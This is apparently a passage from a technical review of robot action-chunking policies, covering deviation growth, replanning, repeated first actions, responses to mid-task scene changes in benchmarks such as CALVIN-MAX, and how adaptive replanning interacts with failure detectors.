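| Task | Shrinks, 24 steps | Unclear, 24 steps | Grows, 24 steps | Shrinks, 8 steps | Unclear, 8 steps | Grows, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 0.0 | 78.9 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 69.7 |
| Hang a tool | 1.4 | 67.4 | 31.3 | 1.2 | 33.2 | 65.6 |
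| Coffee | 5.5 | 76.1 | 18.4 | 5.2 | 52.8 | 42.0 |
| Open a drawer | 2.5 | 93.2 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 19.3 | 77.3 |

The window matters so much because deviations typically grow in the first few steps and then level off. Suppose a deviation grows by 28% per step for four steps, from 1 mm to 2.7 mm, and then stays there. A line fitted to the logarithm of the deviation over steps 1 to 8 has a slope of 0.10, above the threshold of 0.087, so the state counts as unstable. Over 24 steps the slope is only 0.014, below the threshold of 0.029, so the same state falls into the deadband. Goyal therefore warns against quoting a share of unstable states without its window. Stable states are scarce in both windows.

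This makes it doubtful that errors fade by themselves, as the bound by Zhang and colleagues assumes. In the example that illustrated their bound, errors shrink to 0.9 times their size at each step, which corresponds to $\lambda=-0.105$. Fewer than 5% of states reached that rate in every 24-step measurement of blind execution.

Replanning did not reliably shrink deviations either. On the ten tasks with a trained policy, Goyal found only 3 to 88 states per task that were clearly stable under replanning, against hundreds that were not. Cutting a chunk short should help most in states where a deviation grows during blind execution but shrinks when the policy replans. The share of such states was close to zero in all three collections. Replanning often moved a state from clear growth into the deadband, but it rarely produced a clear correction.

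Even the first part of that result may be partly due to the length of the measuring window. On six of the ten tasks the policy predicts only eight actions, so Goyal measured blind growth over 8 steps but growth under replanning over 24. Lengthening the window in this way, without replanning, reduced the share of unstable demonstration states on the cube task from 69.7% to 21.1%. Some of the growth that replanning appears to remove could therefore have levelled off anyway. The RoboCasa measurements don't have this problem because they use 24 steps for both.

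A deviation that doesn't shrink also need not cause a failure, because the method compares the disturbed run with the undisturbed one, not with the goal. If an arm grips a mug 3 mm to the left of where it would have without the disturbance, it has corrected nothing by this measure, even though it picks up the mug. A policy may also leave a deviation uncorrected until the gripper closes, which can be more than 24 steps away, or 1.2 seconds at 20 commands a second.

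Goyal states that the labels don't determine the best $h$, because task success also depends on other factors, such as how well successive actions fit together. Each run contains only one disturbance, so the study doesn't show whether errors from successive chunks add up. They might, because a robot that keeps ending its chunks early may repeat the steep initial error growth each time and never reach the point where it levels off.

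Goyal attributes the lack of correction to training. The task-specific policies learned only from expert demonstrations, which rarely show how to recover from a deviation. Goyal proposes training on disturbed states and the actions that recover from them.

Goyal also trained a network to recognize unstable states from camera images and joint readings. The network ranked an unstable state above a stable one in 63% to 94% of comparisons for blind execution, depending on the task, on both demonstration states and states that the policy visited. The results for replanning were less consistent. It could therefore be easier for a robot to learn where blind execution is risky than where a new observation would help, although a rule for setting $h$ requires both.

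### Starting the same motion again

Replanning can also stop a robot from making progress. If the policy's input has hardly changed, the new chunk will begin with much the same action as the previous one. Suppose a chunk moves the gripper forward for ten steps, then lowers it and closes it. If the policy keeps producing this chunk and the robot executes only the first action each time, the gripper never lowers. The conveyor-belt policy that barely moved at the start of each chunk had a similar problem.

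Luo and colleagues examined this effect on the Square task, using an ACT policy with chunks of 32 actions. Starting from the same state and the same first chunk, they compared replanning after every action with continuing the chunk. During the stretch they highlight, the replanning robot moved its gripper by 19.4 mm, but its successive commands were nearly the same, changing only 3.6% as much as those in the original chunk.

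The proposed cause of the repetition is feature aliasing, meaning that different states look almost the same to the policy. Across 72 states from three tasks, smaller changes in the policy's input or internal features went with smaller changes in the first action. The correlation was 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.49, so aliasing explains only part of the repetition.

They also tried three ways of continuing from each of three states in which first actions repeated. Replanning after every action succeeded from one state, as did executing one full chunk and then switching to the learned rule. Using the learned rule throughout succeeded from two. They chose the states before seeing the outcomes, but three states are too few to do more than illustrate the problem.

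A robot caught in such a loop hesitates until time runs out. An uncertainty signal may not reveal the loop, because the policy can be confident in the action it keeps repeating. Always executing several actions before replanning offers some protection, because it carries the robot past the beginning it keeps repeating.

### Discarding the plan when the world changes

If a camera shifts or somebody moves a block while the robot is acting, the remaining actions are based on an outdated image, so discarding them seems the obvious response. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested this response with paired runs on CALVIN's sequences of five instructions, each limited to 360 steps.

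Each case has three runs that are identical until a particular instruction begins. In the first, nothing changes. In the second, the change is already in place when the instruction begins, and in the third, it happens while the robot is moving. Restoring a saved simulator state caused errors of up to 1 cm, so every run replays its actions from the start in a fresh simulator. Replaying reproduced the original exactly in 283 of 293 control runs without a change.

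The main results cover ten released policies, each tested on 1,526 cases. Across eight core changes, success on the affected instruction fell by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points when the change came during the motion. Changes to what the robot sees, such as camera noise or new lighting, lowered success by an average of 5.4 points less during the motion than at the start of the instruction. Timing made no detectable difference for changes to the robot or the layout of the scene.

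Two further runs help explain why policies do better when a visual change comes late. In the first, the robot discards its queued actions at the moment of the change and replans from the altered image. The second also resets the arm and the policy's memory to their state at the start of the instruction, but leaves the scene changed. The table shows how many percentage points each intervention took off the success rate of the six policies that execute several actions per query. A negative value means the intervention helped.

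| Policy | $h$ | Cost of discarding the queue, with 95% interval | Cost of rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 5 | −0.5 (−3.0 to 2.2) | 3.0 |
| FLOWER | 10 | 1.5 (0.3 to 2.8) | 5.7 |
| MoDE | 10 | 0.2 (−1.6 to 1.9) | 3.2 |
| UniVLA | 12 | 2.1 (−1.0 to 5.2) | 9.2 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 19 | 5.1 (−0.3 to 10.3) | 20.4 |
| X-VLA | 20 | 4.7 (2.4 to 7.1) | 6.2 |

Replanning at the moment of a visual change did not clearly help any policy and clearly hurt X-VLA and FLOWER. The estimated harm was largest for the two policies with the most actions in their queues. Those actions were planned from a clean image, and the objects had not moved, so the old plan was better than a new one based on a corrupted view. Replanning whenever the images look unexpected would discard good plans in these cases. To avoid this, CheckVLA trains its detector on harmless changes such as camera jitter.

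Rewinding reduced success for all ten policies. The robot must repeat work it had already completed, now from the altered view, and it has less time left. Depending on the policy, rewound runs had a median of 28 to 66 fewer steps left than runs in which the change was present from the start. For 3D Diffuser Actor, success was 12.4 points lower after rewinding than in those runs, but the difference shrank to 1.3 points when Pakdamansavoji held both to the same number of remaining steps. Most of the drop for that policy therefore came from the lost time.

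When a block or another object moves, the old plan is out of date. In an exploratory set of 130 such cases, FLOWER's success rate fell from 97.7% to 89.2%. Discarding the queued actions at exactly the right moment recovered 2.3 of the 8.5 percentage points lost, with an interval from −2.3 to 7.1. A practical version queried the policy every two steps and replaced the queued actions when the new ones differed strongly from them. It recovered 1.5 points and took about five times as long to run. Both gains could be due to chance. FLOWER executes only ten actions per query, so a policy with longer chunks might benefit more.

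Better timing helped so little because, in most failed runs, the robot already responded when somebody moved the block it had to grasp. The gripper turned toward the block's new position within a few steps in both failed and successful runs. Only 27 of the 150 failed runs passed through the old position, and the arm never froze.

*LIBERO-MAX* (2026), an earlier benchmark that tested fourteen policies on mid-task changes, is consistent with this result. It reports substantial performance losses at every tested frequency of querying the policy.

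### What replanning does correct

Replanning can still help. If a rule raises the success rate under the same limit, the robot finished more tasks, so the rule prevented some failures and did not merely delay them. PAV's large lead over the fixed settings on a real arm is one example, because all of them had the same limit.

Many errors are small enough for a policy to correct using a new image. If an object is 2 cm from where it appeared in an old image, a policy that can already grasp it can aim again. In one successful bowl-stacking run, *PACE* executed chunks of 27, 30 and 31 actions while the arm approached and carried the bowl. It cut the next chunk to 7 actions so that the robot could take a new image while aligning the bowls, then increased it to 43 once they were aligned.

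A new query also gives the policy another chance to produce a good chunk, as when the robot using ExRL waited for a useful grasp. The benefit depends on how much the new chunk differs from the old one. In simulation, for example, VLA-Corrector gained far more from steering the new chunk than from choosing when to replan.

Replanning works less well when an earlier step of the task has gone wrong. *PACE* shows a failed run in which the robot had to put a pen into a pencil case. The case was only partly open, but the right arm still brought the pen toward it. A new chunk would help only if it first opened the case properly. If the policy never learned to return to that step, replanning more often would only give it more images of the same half-open case.

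Xu and colleagues likewise say that their learned rule for $h$ corrects failures caused by replanning at the wrong time, but that better timing may not be enough when the predicted actions are fundamentally wrong.

### What silence costs

While a robot waits for a better chunk, nobody can easily tell whether one will come. Suppose that in 80% of difficult situations each new chunk has a 10% chance of being good, and that in the other 20% the policy lacks the needed behavior. If the chunks are independent, twenty bad ones in a row raise the probability that the policy lacks the behavior from 20% to 67%, and forty raise it to 94%. A robot that counts its failed queries could call for help at that point, instead of probably spending the rest of its time limit on a task it can't do.

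When the first actions repeat, the count is less informative, because twenty nearly identical chunks provide little more evidence than one. The repetition is still a reason to stop replanning in the same way.

A robot that completes an instruction despite a problem, without alerting anyone, may still be more likely to fail the next one. In CALVIN-MAX, the core changes stayed in place after the affected instruction. Among cases in which a policy completed that instruction both with and without the change, it was 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points less likely to complete the next one after a change. The drop was about the same whether the change had come during the motion or before it. These policies did not adapt $h$, but an adaptive rule that got the robot through one instruction would still leave a bumped camera crooked for the next, whereas an alarm would let a person straighten it.

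A separate failure detector could catch what replanning doesn't fix, but adaptation may change the signs it relies on. In the CheckVLA example, the object slips at step 15 and the alarm comes at step 20. If an adaptive rule had already replanned at step 18, the comparison would restart from an image in which the object has slipped, and the alarm might never sound. This is harmless if the new chunk corrects the grip, but otherwise the robot may continue failing without a warning. Choosing samples by consistency could also hide disagreement between successive chunks from a detector that looks for it.

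Adaptation can also cause false alarms. Lee and Har's threshold applies to the highest score in a run, and about 5% of successful runs exceed it. If an adaptive rule doubles the number of queries per run and the scores are independent, nearly 10% of successful runs will exceed the same threshold. Engineers would therefore have to recalibrate the threshold with the adaptive rule running.

A fair test of the combination would also need more than the usual labels. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* defines a detector's task as recognizing, as early as possible, a run that will not finish in time. Under that definition, a detector could get credit for an alarm that comes after the mug has fallen. To test whether adaptation hides warning signs, engineers could run the same detector with and without the adaptive rule, set its threshold separately for each, and count the alarms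 that come while a person can still prevent the damage.
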